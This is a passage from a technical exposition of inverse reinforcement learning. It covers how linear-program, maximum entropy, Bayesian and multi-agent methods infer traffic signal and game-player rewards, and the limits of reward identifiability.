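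For the two-state signal, the margin is $0.4\,(V_S - V_L) + 0.5\,(V_S - V_L)$, or about $1.29\,(\theta_S - \theta_L)$. Suppose $\theta_{\max} = 1$ and the program subtracts an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute rewards. Raising $\theta_S$ from 0 to 1 increases the margin by about 1.29 and the penalty by $\lambda$, and so does lowering $\theta_L$ from 0 to −1. The program therefore returns $(1, -1)$ if $\lambda$ is below about 1.29 and $(0, 0)$ if it is above.

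The record is the same in both cases. It determines which of the two states has the higher reward, while $\theta_{\max}$ and $\lambda$ determine the size of the rewards. With $\theta_{\max} = 10$ and a small penalty, the inferred rewards are $(10, -10)$. An operator who hates long queues and one who barely minds them get identical rewards if they make the same choices. This is a problem when a controller adds the rewards together, because the sum depends on their sizes.

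A penalty can even reduce an agent's inferred reward to zero. Suppose a second signal has the same observed behaviour, but its alternative action is nearly as good, leading to a short queue with probability 0.7 from S and 0.4 from L. Its margin is only about $0.57\,(\theta_S - \theta_L)$. If both programs use $\lambda = 1$, the inferred reward is $(1, -1)$ for the first signal and $(0, 0)$ for the second. The second signal's operator may care just as much about queues, but had less influence over them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) describes a way to choose settings such as $\lambda$ automatically, so the user doesn't have to guess, but the scale still depends on a rule outside the data.

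The answer $(1, -1)$ also has the wrong long-run average. An average-adjusted reward should average zero, as *Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows in its general treatment of the value equation. Under the observed behaviour, the queue is short six sevenths of the time, so $(1, -1)$ averages 5/7. The program has no constraint requiring a zero average.

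Subtracting 5/7 from both rewards would make the average zero without changing any comparison between actions. Requiring a zero average inside the program would instead give $(1/6, -1)$, which changes the scale by shrinking the gap between the two states' rewards from 2 to about 1.17.

Natarajan and colleagues also suggest estimating the average reward from the trajectories and adding it back to $\theta$ to recover $r$. This won't work because the trajectories contain no rewards, but the controller can use $\theta$ directly.

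### What each penalty produces

The 2010 experiment compared three penalties. The L1 penalty is based on the sum of the absolute rewards, the L2 penalty on the sum of their squares, and the L∞ penalty on only the largest absolute reward. The problem remains a linear program with L1 or L∞ but becomes a quadratic program with L2.

A signal with three queue levels shows how they differ. Suppose the observed action leads to a low, medium or high queue with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whatever the queue is now. The alternative leads to them with probabilities 0.2, 0.35 and 0.45. The margin over all three states is then

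$$1.5\,\theta_{\text{low}} - 0.45\,\theta_{\text{medium}} - 1.05\,\theta_{\text{high}}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.7$ and $\theta_{\max} = 1$, the three penalties give these rewards:

| Penalty | Low queue | Medium queue | High queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| L2 (squared) | 1 | −0.32 | −0.75 |
| L∞ | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Under L1, a state gets a nonzero reward only if its coefficient in the margin is larger than $\lambda$. The medium queue's coefficient is 0.45, so its reward is zero. L2 penalizes small rewards very little, so every state gets a reward proportional to its coefficient, up to the bound. Under L∞, once one state has a reward of 1, moving the others to 1 or −1 adds no penalty, so the program sets every reward to 1 or −1.

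Natarajan and colleagues saw the same patterns in their traffic rewards: few non-zero values with L1, smooth ones with L2 and sharply separated ones with L∞. They used the L1 rewards in the controller. All three rewards explain the observed signal equally well, but the choice between them can change the controller's decisions because they value a medium queue differently. The L1 reward places it halfway between low and high, while the L∞ reward makes it as bad as a high one. A controller choosing between two medium queues and one low and one high queue would be indifferent under L1, but would prefer the low and high pair under L2 and L∞.

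### Coordinated behaviour reveals only a weighted total

So far there has been one agent. In the version for several agents, the states describe the whole network, $a_1$ and $a$ are joint actions, and $\theta$ becomes a weighted total,

$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\theta_i = \Theta w,$$

where $\Theta$ is a matrix with one column of rewards for each agent. The optimality condition becomes

$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - P_{a_1})^{-1}\,\Theta w \;\ge\; 0.$$

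The individual rewards enter this condition only through the total $\Theta w$. Adding any vector $d$ to $w_1\theta_1$ and subtracting it from $w_2\theta_2$ leaves that total unchanged. Suppose two agents have equal weights of ½ and the total is 0.5 for a short queue on a shared road and −0.5 for a long one. Both agents may have rewards of $(0.5, -0.5)$, or one may have $(1, -1)$ and the other $(0, 0)$. This ambiguity remains even when the observer knows the joint policy perfectly, so a longer record would not help.

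Lin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two agents who maximise the sum of their values. Their necessary and sufficient condition for the observed behaviour contains the two rewards only as $r_1 + r_2$. To obtain separate rewards, they add a prior, which is an assumption about which rewards are likely before any behaviour is observed, and choose the most probable pair that satisfies the condition. The split between the agents therefore depends on the priors and not on the behaviour. If the two priors are identical, each agent gets half the total. If both priors centre on zero but one has three times the variance of the other, the agent with the larger variance gets three quarters.

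In the joint program of 2010, the penalty also applies to the total reward, so only the bound $\theta_{\max}$ limits the individual rewards. An L1 penalty makes the total zero in many states, and a zero total allows the widest range of splits between the agents. For example, agent 1's reward could be 1 and agent 2's −1, or the other way round. The choice of split does not matter if the controller keeps the equal weights. If the network's manager changes them to 0.75 and 0.25, the first split gives the state a weighted total of 0.5 and the second gives it −0.5.

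In a shorter account, Natarajan and colleagues describe a small test of joint inference in which a hand-coded central controller steered agents towards the middle of a 5 × 5 grid. The inferred value function peaked at the middle, which they take as proof of concept that the method can recover the true reward and value functions. The method did find the goal, but all the agents had the same one, so the test could not show whether the method assigns different goals to the right agents.

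An observer can learn more from coordinated behaviour if something restricts how the rewards may trade off. The test by Snow and Krishnamurthy also reconstructs a utility function for each agent from that agent's own responses as the shared limit changes. Because each utility depends only on that agent's actions, an observer cannot move a preference about agent 1's actions from agent 1's utility to agent 2's. The reconstructed utilities fit the choices, but other utilities may fit them too.

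Traffic signals could provide a similar restriction. If each signal's reward depends only on its own queues, no change in signal 2's reward can offset lowering signal 1's reward for short queues alone. The total stays the same only if all of one signal's rewards fall by a constant and all of the other's rise by the same amount. So the total would determine each signal's reward up to a constant. Using this directly would still require working with 43 million joint states.

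### One program for each signal

Natarajan and colleagues instead solve a separate program for each signal. They set all the weights to $1/M$, because multiplying unknown weights by unknown rewards would make the constraints much harder to handle. They also assume that the states and actions divide up by agent. Each program has the single-agent form above, with transition probabilities for that signal's own queues.

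This makes the four programs small and easy to solve. Each signal has 81 unknown rewards and three alternatives in each of 81 states, so its program has 243 optimality conditions.

Inferring each signal's reward separately also changes the objective, as Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge. If the signals do not interact, the next-best joint action changes just one light, at the signal where the change reduces value least. The joint margin in each joint state is therefore the smallest of the individual margins. The separate programs instead maximise every signal's margin, regardless of how large the others are. This is one reason why each signal's rewards end up at the limit that the settings allow.

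The separate programs produce individual rewards only under the assumption that each agent optimises alone in its own local state. Evidence for that assumption has to come from outside the programs, such as from the checks on the record.

Suppose the assumption is false, and a traffic centre makes the two-state signal hold cars back whenever the queue is long, to reduce traffic at a neighbouring signal. The recorded action is then the usual one in state S but the table's alternative in state L. The comparison in S requires $V_S \ge V_L$, and the one in L requires $V_L \ge V_S$. Both hold only if the two states have equal rewards, and any penalty then reduces these to zero. If the centre also made the signal take the alternative in state S, the program would return $(-1, 1)$, which incorrectly assigns the signal a higher reward for long queues.

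An all-zero result can therefore mean either that the penalty is too large or that the behaviour contradicts the assumption that the agent optimises alone. If the rewards remain flat when $\lambda$ is lowered, the penalty is not the cause. Mistakes have the same effect as hidden orders. In this example, a consistently wrong choice in one state erases everything the other state revealed.

The method also requires transition probabilities for the actions an agent did not take. Natarajan and colleagues estimate transition probabilities from the trajectories, which average about 185 observations per state. But the hand-written rules always choose the same signal pattern in a given state, so the trajectories contain no examples of the other three patterns in that state. The missing probabilities have to come from a simulator, a model of how queues grow and clear, or times when someone ran the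 signals differently. If these estimates make an alternative look worse than it is, they overstate the observed action's margin over it.

### What maximum entropy methods change

Most later methods drop the requirement that every recorded action was optimal. Maximum entropy IRL chooses the most random distribution of behaviour that matches the observed averages. Suresh explains in *A Primer on Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this distribution makes the fewest assumptions beyond what the record supports. In an MDP, it leads to the Boltzmann formula, with values that include a bonus for varied choices.

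The algorithm adjusts the reward until the model's behaviour matches the recorded behaviour. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of such methods for travel behaviour, gives the rule for a reward that is a weighted sum of features. Each weight changes in proportion to the feature's observed total minus its total under the model. If an operator's queue was long in 10% of steps but the model's policy leaves it long in 15%, the algorithm lowers the reward for a long queue.

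This approach, unlike the linear program, uses how often the agent chose each action. Suppose an operator in state L takes the better action 75% of the time, and $\beta = 1$. Under the Boltzmann formula, the difference in value between the actions is $\ln(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$. This difference equals $0.5\,(V_S - V_L)$, so $V_S - V_L$ is about 2.20, and the maximum entropy value equation gives $\theta_S - \theta_L$ as about 1.48. If the operator takes the better action only 60% of the time, $\theta_S - \theta_L$ is about 0.53.

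The model can also be tested against the record. With a value difference of 2.20, it predicts that the first operator will take the better action about 71% of the time in state S. If the true figure is 50%, a reward that depends only on the state does not fit.

The record still does not determine the scale of the rewards, which depends on the assumed $\beta$, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* also notes. The method would not have found a scale in the 2010 data either, because a model of noisy choice can always fit behaviour that does not vary better by making the rewards larger. It would need a bound or a penalty too.

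Wu, Ke and Wu (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion*, combine maximum entropy with the average rewards that Natarajan and colleagues preferred. In each round, their algorithm improves the policy a little under the current reward, without solving the whole control problem, then compares the result with the expert's behaviour and adjusts the reward. It does not require the expert's discount factor. They prove that the algorithm converges, and in simulated robot tasks it recovered rewards with less error than earlier methods.

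### How much of the reward later methods can identify

Once rewards may depend on actions, even perfect knowledge of a noisy policy leaves a large family of them. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that the observer can choose any value function $V$ and find a reward to go with it. For $\beta = 1$ and discounted rewards, that reward is

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

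Choosing a different $V$ changes the reward by potential shaping, which leaves the best policy unchanged. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed transition probabilities, behaviour of this kind identifies the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes in situations the agent never reaches.

A central controller breaks the condition that transitions are fixed when it changes the lights at neighbouring intersections, because this changes a signal's local transition probabilities. The last term in the formula then no longer cancels, and two rewards that were interchangeable for the original signal can make different actions optimal. The 2010 restriction to rewards on states avoids much of this ambiguity, but it excludes rewards such as a penalty for switching.

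One remedy is to observe the same agent under different conditions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that the inferred rewards transfer to new environments, even if the observer cannot identify them completely, when the transition matrices of the observed environments are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). Records of a traffic signal at rush hour and at night might supply this variety, provided its operator wanted the same things at both times.

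Another remedy is to impose a normalisation, an extra equation that selects one reward from the family. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) uses one to reduce maximum entropy IRL to standard prediction tasks, first learning which action the agent takes in each state and then estimating the values by regression. A common choice is to assume that some known policy, such as choosing lights at random, earns an expected reward of zero in every state. This makes the answer unique but not necessarily correct. If a signal's true reward depends only on its queues, every policy earns the same immediate reward in a given state. The normalisation would then require that reward to be zero, however long the queues are.

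Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general normalisation to infer a separate reward for each of many agents in the same environment. They assume that the agents' choice patterns are mixtures of a few shared ones. An agent therefore doesn't have to visit every state, as long as other agents do and the states it visits are enough to identify its mixture. The method's computing time grew slowly with the number of agents, and with 128 agents it was up to 13 times faster than a method that treats each agent separately. Like the separate programs of 2010, it models agents that do not affect one another.

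### Keeping a range of rewards instead of one

Bayesian IRL infers a probability distribution over possible rewards, so it does not have to choose a single one. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get this distribution, called the posterior, by combining a prior with the evidence from an expert's actions.

In the two-state example, suppose all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely before any behaviour is observed, and the agent never makes mistakes. Observing the signal rules out every pair with $\theta_S < \theta_L$ and leaves the rest equally likely. The average of the remaining pairs is $(1/3, -1/3)$, and the gap between the two rewards exceeds 1 with probability only 25%. The linear program returns a gap of 2, the largest possible.

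Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, also favour an average. They plan in new settings using the centroid, or average, of the set of rewards compatible with the behaviour. This average still depends on which rewards the observer allows, so a wider bound on the rewards produces a larger average.

For years, the main obstacle to Bayesian IRL was computing time. The usual approach tries many reward functions and has to find the best policy for each. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) instead learn a distribution over the values of actions and compute the rewards from it in a single step. Their method works on driving simulations and two Atari games, and it is the first Bayesian IRL method to learn from raw pixels.

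With a posterior over each signal's reward, the controller's designers could draw many combinations of plausible rewards and check whether a joint policy does well under most of them. How useful this is depends on which states the data cover. Bajgar and colleagues train their posterior only on states where they have data, and recommend adding states from other trajectories because uncertainty matters most in states the expert has not visited. A controller for the whole network may well take the signals into such states.

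## Inferring rewards when the agents respond to one another

An operator who holds cars back because the next junction is full is responding to another agent. The separate programs of 2010 do not account for such responses. Treating the other agent as a moving obstacle distorts the inferred reward, so the observer needs a model of how the other agents choose their actions.

### One single-agent problem for each agent

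Fu and colleagues use a three-step method that builds on the fact that a game becomes an MDP for one agent once the others' policies are fixed.

1. Estimate every agent's policy from the record, for example by behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict an agent's action from the state.
2. For each agent, hold the other agents' estimated policies fixed and work out the MDP that the agent faces.
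3. Solve an ordinary single-agent IRL problem in that MDP.

The transition probabilities in step 2 are averages over what the others might do:

$$P^{\pi_{-i}}(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} p(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \ne i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s),$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of every agent except $i$. Suppose a green light at one signal shortens its queue with probability 0.9 if the neighbour holds its cars and 0.5 if the neighbour releases them. If the neighbour holds them 70% of the time in this state, the averaged probability is 0.78.

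The other agents' policies are fixed here, but their actions depend on the state. If a signal's choice changes the state, its neighbour may act differently in the new state, and the MDP includes that response. A moving obstacle would not respond to the signal's choice. The method also doesn't need to compute an equilibrium of the whole game, which is hard to find and may not be unique.

Fu and colleagues prove that the observed behaviour is an approximate equilibrium of the rewards inferred this way. The proof uses a property called utility matching. Suppose an IRL method infers a reward from a policy, and a learner then finds the best policy for that reward. The method and learner together are $\varepsilon$-utility matching if the original and learned policies earn returns within $\varepsilon$ of each other under every reward in the class considered.

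Let $\pi^E$ be the observed policies, $\hat R_i$ the total discounted reward of agent $i$ under its inferred reward function, and $\pi_i$ the policy that maximises $\hat R_i$ while the others keep to $\pi^E$. Utility matching holds for every reward, so it holds for the inferred one:

$$\hat R_i(\pi_i, \pi^E_{-i}) - \hat R_i(\pi^E_i, \pi^E_{-i}) \le \varepsilon.$$

The first term is the most that agent $i$ could earn if it alone changed its policy, so the agent cannot gain more than $\varepsilon$ by doing so. The same holds for every agent, so the observed policies are an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium under the inferred rewards.

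Utility matching also excludes all-zero rewards, because a learner with nothing to maximise could settle on a policy that does badly under other rewards.

The theorem concerns how well the inferred rewards fit the observed behaviour, and it does not require that behaviour to be an equilibrium of the true rewards. If a coordinator always tells the two drivers at the crossing to stop, the inferred rewards make each driver prefer stopping when the other stops, although under the original table each would rather go.

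For games with a single round, Fu and colleagues prove a stronger result: if the agents relearn their policies from the inferred rewards, the relearned policies are also close to an equilibrium of the true rewards. The proof replaces the observed policies with the relearned ones one agent at a time, and each replacement changes any agent's return by at most $\varepsilon$. With $N$ agents, an agent's possible gain from deviating grows by at most $2N\varepsilon$. This argument fails in most Markov games, because replacing one agent's policy also changes which states the others reach.

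The method still worked in a Markov game called Keep-Away, in which one simulated agent tries to reach a target and another tries to push it away. Regret is the most that either player could gain under the true rewards by changing only its own policy. It averaged 0.011 for the original players, 0.067 for players trained on the inferred rewards and 41.3 for random policies. Behavioural cloning did slightly better, at 0.032, though Fu and colleagues regard the two methods as roughly equal. Despite the low regret, the first player's average return was −6.50 with the policies trained on inferred rewards, compared with −3.84 with the original policies.

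### Errors in the copied policies

The first step matters more than it may seem, because each agent's MDP contains copies of all the others. Suppose every copied policy differs from the true one by at most $c$ in every state, measured by total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions. Fu and colleagues show that this can add up to

$$\frac{2\, r_{\max} N c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

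to the error in utility matching, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. With four agents, $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards no larger than 1 and a copying error of 1%, the bound is 8. Total returns cannot exceed 10, so the guarantee is then almost empty. A copying error of 0.1% brings the bound down to 0.8.

*Matching Multiple Experts* explains when copies of equilibrium players are safe to use. If the experts visit every state, and the copies take each action in each state as often as the experts do, the copies play the same equilibrium. But the record doesn't show what the experts would do in states they never visit, and a player who deviates may lead the copies into those states.

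Even a small error on visited states can matter. In one example, a chain of states leads to a distant state where player 2's action determines whether player 1 gains or loses 1. The experts spend so little of their discounted time there that a mistake in copying player 2 barely raises the average error, but it can change player 1's best action in every state. An IRL method that relied on this copy would fit player 1's behaviour in the wrong MDP.

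The paper finds a better guarantee when each expert's policy is dominant, meaning best whatever the others do. With $n$ agents and an average copying error of $\varepsilon$, no agent facing the copies can gain more than $2n\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ by deviating. Without dominant policies, the bound has an extra term for how sharply an agent's best response changes when the others' policies change slightly. Random exploration by the agents tends to make that change smoother. Traffic operators are unlikely to have dominant policies, since the best light pattern depends on the traffic their neighbours send.

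### New partners

A reward that explains an agent's behaviour with its usual partners may wrongly predict its behaviour with others. Fu and colleagues demonstrate this with Chicken, a game similar to the drivers' game. A driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains a little, but if both go straight, they crash and lose 10 each. In the recorded behaviour, driver 1 always swerves and driver 2 always goes straight.

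| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Driver 1's inferred reward | 0.255 | −0.245 |
| Driver 2's inferred reward | −0.233 | 0.267 |

These rewards don't depend on what the other driver does, and they explain the record perfectly. But they describe two drivers with no conflict between them, one of whom likes swerving. The real driver 1 swerves only to avoid a crash and would go straight if paired with a driver who always swerves, whereas a driver with the inferred reward would still swerve.

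Fu and colleagues measured the effect of such mistakes in a second experiment. Four simulated players bid in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. On average, the item was worth 1.0 to player 1 and 1.33, 1.66 and 2.0 to the others. They inferred player 1's reward from this auction, then lowered the other three averages by 1 and had player 1 bid against the new opponents.

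| How player 1 chose its bids | Payoff, original opponents | Payoff, new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play with the true reward | 0.257 | 0.464 |
| Copied strategy | 0.208 | 0.386 |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 0.223 | 0.366 |
| Inferred reward, a single valuation | 0.252 | 0.458 |

The neural network could represent almost any reward, but against new opponents it earned 79% of what the true reward did, no better than copying the old strategy. The last method assumed the rules of the auction and estimated only one number, how much player 1 valued the item on average. It earned 99%. Both methods learned from the same kind of record, so the advantage came from the rules the researchers supplied.

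Fu and colleagues propose a stricter standard for inferred rewards, called player-agnostic rationality. Whatever policies the other agents adopt, an agent's best return under its inferred reward should be within $\varepsilon$ of its best return under its true reward. A central controller needs inferred rewards that meet at least this standard, because it changes all the agents' policies at once, so each agent faces new behaviour from the others.

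### Two players who always defect

The smallest example of the difficulty has two players who always defect. The record fits the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both would do better if they cooperated:

| Prisoner's dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

It fits just as well a game in which defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0, whatever the other player does:

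| Independent game | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

While player 2 defects, player 1 gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting in both games. The same is true for player 2 while player 1 defects. A longer record of the same behaviour, or even perfect knowledge of the players' policies, would not show which game they are playing.

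The right choice for a controller that maximises the sum of the agents' rewards depends on which game they are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, it should make both players cooperate, which raises the total from 2 to 6. In the independent game, it should not change their behaviour, because mutual cooperation would lower the total from 2 to 0.

Equilibrium behaviour provides evidence only about changes by one agent at a time, whereas a controller can change several agents' actions at once. In any joint state of the four traffic signals, the observed joint action has 255 alternatives, only 12 of which change a single signal. The equilibrium conditions directly compare the observed action with those 12 but not with the other 243.

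The reduction to single-agent problems always infers something like the independent game here, rather than the prisoner's dilemma, because it assumes that each agent's reward depends on its own action but not on the others' actions. In a game with a single round, the sum of such rewards has a separate part for each agent, so the controller maximises each part separately and repeats what the agents were already doing. If the true game is the prisoner's dilemma, the resulting total reward is 4 less than the possible 6.

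Traffic is an easier case because a neighbour's light affects a signal mainly by changing its queue, and the signal's reward depends on that queue. A controller with a good model of how cars move can therefore discover that holding cars at one junction helps the next, even without a record of the two signals cooperating. The problem returns if operators care directly about what a neighbour does, or if coordinated control produces queues that never occurred in the record.

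Watching player 1 with a cooperative partner would reveal more, but not enough. It would show how strongly player 1 prefers defecting to cooperating when player 2 cooperates. It would not show how much player 1 benefits from player 2's cooperation, because player 1's own choice does not affect that benefit. Subtract 3 from each player's reward in the prisoner's dilemma whenever the other player cooperates:

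| Altered dilemma | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| Player 1 defects | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every choice either player could face is the same as before, but the rewards for mutual cooperation now total 0. To learn what a player gains from another's cooperation, the observer needs to see the player act to bring it about. In the experiments by Neumeyer and colleagues, the agent that led its partner to a certain place provided this kind of evidence.

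### The set of rewards that fit

An observer can describe all the rewards that fit the behaviour instead of picking one. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2025) defines the feasible reward set of a Markov game as every combination of rewards, one for each agent, under which the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium. When two agents both defect, the feasible set includes the rewards of both the prisoner's dilemma and the independent game.

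An earlier version of Freihaut and Ramponi's paper illustrates the set with the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. The table compares Lin and colleagues' payoffs for this game with two other assignments of rewards. All three fit a record in which both players always hunt the stag.

| Player 1, player 2 | Stag hunt | Feasible rewards A | Feasible rewards B |
|---|---|---|---|
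| Stag, stag | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Stag, hare | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, stag | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, hare | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |

In the stag hunt, both players hunting hares is also an equilibrium. Rewards A remove it and make hunting the stag the best choice whatever the other player does. Rewards B create two new equilibria, in which one player hunts the stag and the other a hare. Two agents trained on rewards B might settle on one of these, but in the real stag hunt, the agent hunting the stag alone would get nothing and could gain 1 by switching.

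Freihaut and Ramponi prove that such errors can be about as large as possible. For any method that picks a non-constant reward from the feasible set, there is a Markov game in which agents trained on that reward can end up far from equilibrium. The most one agent could then gain by deviating is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same order as the total discounted reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this gain is on the order of 100 times the reward of a single step.

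They suggest requiring the inferred rewards to be consistent with every equilibrium of the true game. In the stag hunt, this would exclude both A and B, because hare and hare is not an equilibrium under either. But an observer rarely sees all the equilibria, and computing even one is intractable in general. The requirement would not help with the two defectors, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of either game.

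Inferred rewards can still be useful in new settings. Freihaut and Ramponi also recovered rewards from two agents crossing a 3 × 3 grid to their goals, then changed the grid. Behavioural cloning was at first better on the original grid, but policies computed from the inferred rewards did better on the altered grids, especially with more data. When an obstacle blocked the old route, agent 1 never reached its goal under the cloned policy. The obstacle changed how the agents could move, but each still pursued its own goal, whereas a controller also changes whose goals the agents pursue.

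### Shaping that stops being harmless

Potential shaping can become harmful when a controller changes an agent's transition probabilities. In the single-agent reduction, those probabilities are averages over the other agents' current policies, so they change whenever the controller changes what those agents do. Freihaut and Ramponi's formula for feasible rewards contains the same kind of average.

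Suppose the shaping gives a short queue a potential of 10 and a long queue 0, with $\gamma = 0.9$. While the neighbour holds its cars back, a north–south green leads to a short queue with probability 0.9, and the alternative with probability 0.5. The shaping adds $0.9 \times 10 \times 0.9 = 8.1$ to the reward for green and 4.5 to the reward for the alternative. It also lowers the value of arriving at a short queue by 10. After discounting, this reduction cancels both bonuses, so the signal behaves as before.

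Now a controller makes the neighbour release its cars, and green leads to a short queue only 60% of the time. The inferred reward still includes green's full bonus of 8.1, but the lower value of a short queue cancels only 5.4 of it. This leaves green with a spurious advantage of 2.7, so the controller may choose green even when the alternative is better.

A shaping term that used the transition probabilities for every combination of actions would adjust to the neighbour's new behaviour. Adding several rewards shaped in this way gives a shaped version of the sum of the original rewards, so the controller's best policy is unchanged too. The reduction cannot represent such a term because its rewards do not depend on the other agents' actions.

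### Assuming a kind of equilibrium

An observer can learn more from the same record by assuming more about how the agents reached their behaviour. Lin and colleagues do this for two players and five solution concepts, which are definitions of what counts as a solution to a game. The observer must already know which concept the players follow, since their actions do not reveal it. Applying the five concepts to two players who always defect shows how much the inferred rewards depend on this choice.

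| Solution concept | What it requires of the observed actions | Could the game be the prisoner's dilemma? |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative strategy | No other pair of actions has a higher total | No, mutual cooperation totals 6 |
| Coordination equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium that gives each player its highest possible reward | No, each player could get more than 1 |
| Adversarial equilibrium | A Nash equilibrium in which neither player is hurt if the other changes | Yes |
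| Utilitarian Nash equilibrium | The Nash equilibrium with the highest total | Yes |
| Utilitarian correlated equilibrium | The highest total among equilibria in which a shared signal may guide the players | Yes |

All five concepts allow the independent game, but only three also allow the prisoner's dilemma. An observer who assumes one of the other two, a cooperative strategy or a coordination equilibrium, rules out the prisoner's dilemma before looking at the recorded behaviour, so the controller will never try mutual cooperation.

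The method can be very accurate when the assumed concept is right. Lin and colleagues tested it on two small grid games in which agents try to reach home without colliding. They scaled the inferred rewards to run from 0 to 1 before measuring the error. In one game with players at a utilitarian Nash equilibrium, the method's error was 0, compared with 0.271 for single-agent IRL and 0.104 for an earlier method that assumed only some Nash equilibrium. With a coordination equilibrium, the errors were 0.026, 0.409 and 0.085, in the same order.

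These figures depend on the observer having the exact policies, the right solution concept and a model of how the game works. They also depend on assumptions Lin and colleagues built in about the rewards, such as that the rewards depended mainly on reaching home.

Their simulated soccer game shows how much such assumptions can contribute. A player trained on inferred rewards faced an opponent that used the true ones. With a weak prior, which encoded little more than the idea that having the ball is good, the player won no games and lost 32% in one setting. With the same recorded play but a strong prior, it won 25.3% and lost 24.8%. The strong prior encoded the assumptions that the best places to have the ball are directly in front of the goal and that the value of a shot depends only on the shooter's position.

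### Learning from noisy choices

If players sometimes make worse choices, the record contains a wider range of joint actions. Yu and colleagues assume that each agent follows the Boltzmann formula, using action values averaged over what the others might do. Haynam, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, restate the condition as

$$\pi_i(a_i \mid s) \propto \exp\Big(\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\big[Q_i(s, a_i, a_{-i})\big]\Big).$$

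When all the agents satisfy this condition at once, economists call the result a quantal response equilibrium. The frequency of each action now gives information about how much the rewards differ, as in single-agent maximum entropy IRL.

However, noise alone does not distinguish the two games. In the prisoner's dilemma with $\beta = 1$, each player cooperates about 23% of the time. Averaged over the other player's choices, defecting is worth about 1.23 more than cooperating. An independent game in which defecting is worth that much more, instead of 1 more, produces exactly the same frequencies, so an observer who sees all four pairs of actions still cannot tell whether mutual cooperation is good for the players.

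Freihaut and Ramponi show that this holds in general. For two players with policies $\mu$ and $\nu$, player 1's reward has to satisfy

$$\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, R(s,a,b) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mu(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'}\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s,a,b)\, V(s').$$

The left side is an average over player 2's actions. If each player has four actions, player 1 has 16 unknown rewards in each state, but the formula gives only four equations. Without further assumptions, an observer can recover at most the averaged reward.

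Recovering even that requires player 1's responses to two different opponents, with enough variation in the transitions. It also requires the averaged rewards to be the same against both. A prisoner's dilemma does not meet this condition, because the reward for defecting rises from 1 to 5 when the opponent switches from always defecting to always cooperating.

The observer can recover player 1's full reward if it is the sum of a part that depends on player 1's action and a part that depends on player 2's. The observer needs records from two suitable environments and, if player 2's policy differs between them, must also assume that one of player 2's actions contributes nothing to player 1's reward. The prisoner's dilemma above does not split this way, because defecting gains player 1 an extra 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Even if the reward does split, the conditions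 for recovering it fail when there is only one state, because player 1 then cannot influence what player 2 does next.

Noise does help in other ways. In simulations based on the stag hunt, Freihaut and Ramponi found that rewards inferred from noisy players created no new equilibria of the kind in rewards B. These rewards also correlated more strongly with the true rewards than those inferred from a Nash equilibrium did.

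They favour this approach partly because noise leaves only one equilibrium, but this holds only with enough noise. In the stag hunt with $\beta = 1$, both players choose at random in the only equilibrium. With less noise, at $\beta = 5$, there are three equilibria, in which both players hunt the stag about 1%, 50% or 99% of the time. According to Fu and colleagues, the method of Yu and colleagues needs a game with a unique equilibrium, so it may not suit agents skilled enough to settle into conventions.

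Inferring rewards from noisy behaviour also requires a lot of data when some actions are rare. The number of samples required by Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee grows with the inverse fourth power of the smallest action probability, so it increases ten-thousandfold if that probability falls from 10% to 1%. The bound also includes the product of the numbers of actions available to each agent, so it grows exponentially with the number of agents.

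### Averaging out the other agents

Haynam and colleagues' method learns a marginalised value for each agent's actions, which is an action's value averaged over what the other agents do. Each agent's policy follows from these values by the Boltzmann formula, so a single-agent learning rule can fit the values to the experts' choices. The method then fits a reward function whose averages match the learned values.

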